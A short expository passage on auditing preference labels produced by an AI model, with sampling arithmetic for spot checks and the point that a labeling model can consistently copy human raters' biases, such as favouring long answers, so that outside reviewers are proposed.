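Developers are most likely to skip human labels on pairs where the model seems confident. Xu and colleagues had people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those the model labeled most confidently, to make sure the model was labeling roughly as intended. In a set of 50,000 pairs, that is fewer than 50. If the model were wrong on 3% of its confident labels, a sample of 50 would contain no mistakes about a fifth of the time. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 mistakes, perhaps enough to show what they had in common.

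Those mistakes may well come from people. A model that labels preferences follows principles and examples that people wrote, and it may have been trained on human ratings. If the researchers' examples favour long answers, the model can apply that preference to every pair in the dataset, far more consistently than a tired rater would. Its labels will then match the human standard closely, so a test that scores them by that match will count the copied error as a success.

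Raters trained on the same course and examples are therefore a poor choice for checking the confident labels. A developer could instead hire a few people from outside the project, give them plenty of time, and ask them to explain each choice.
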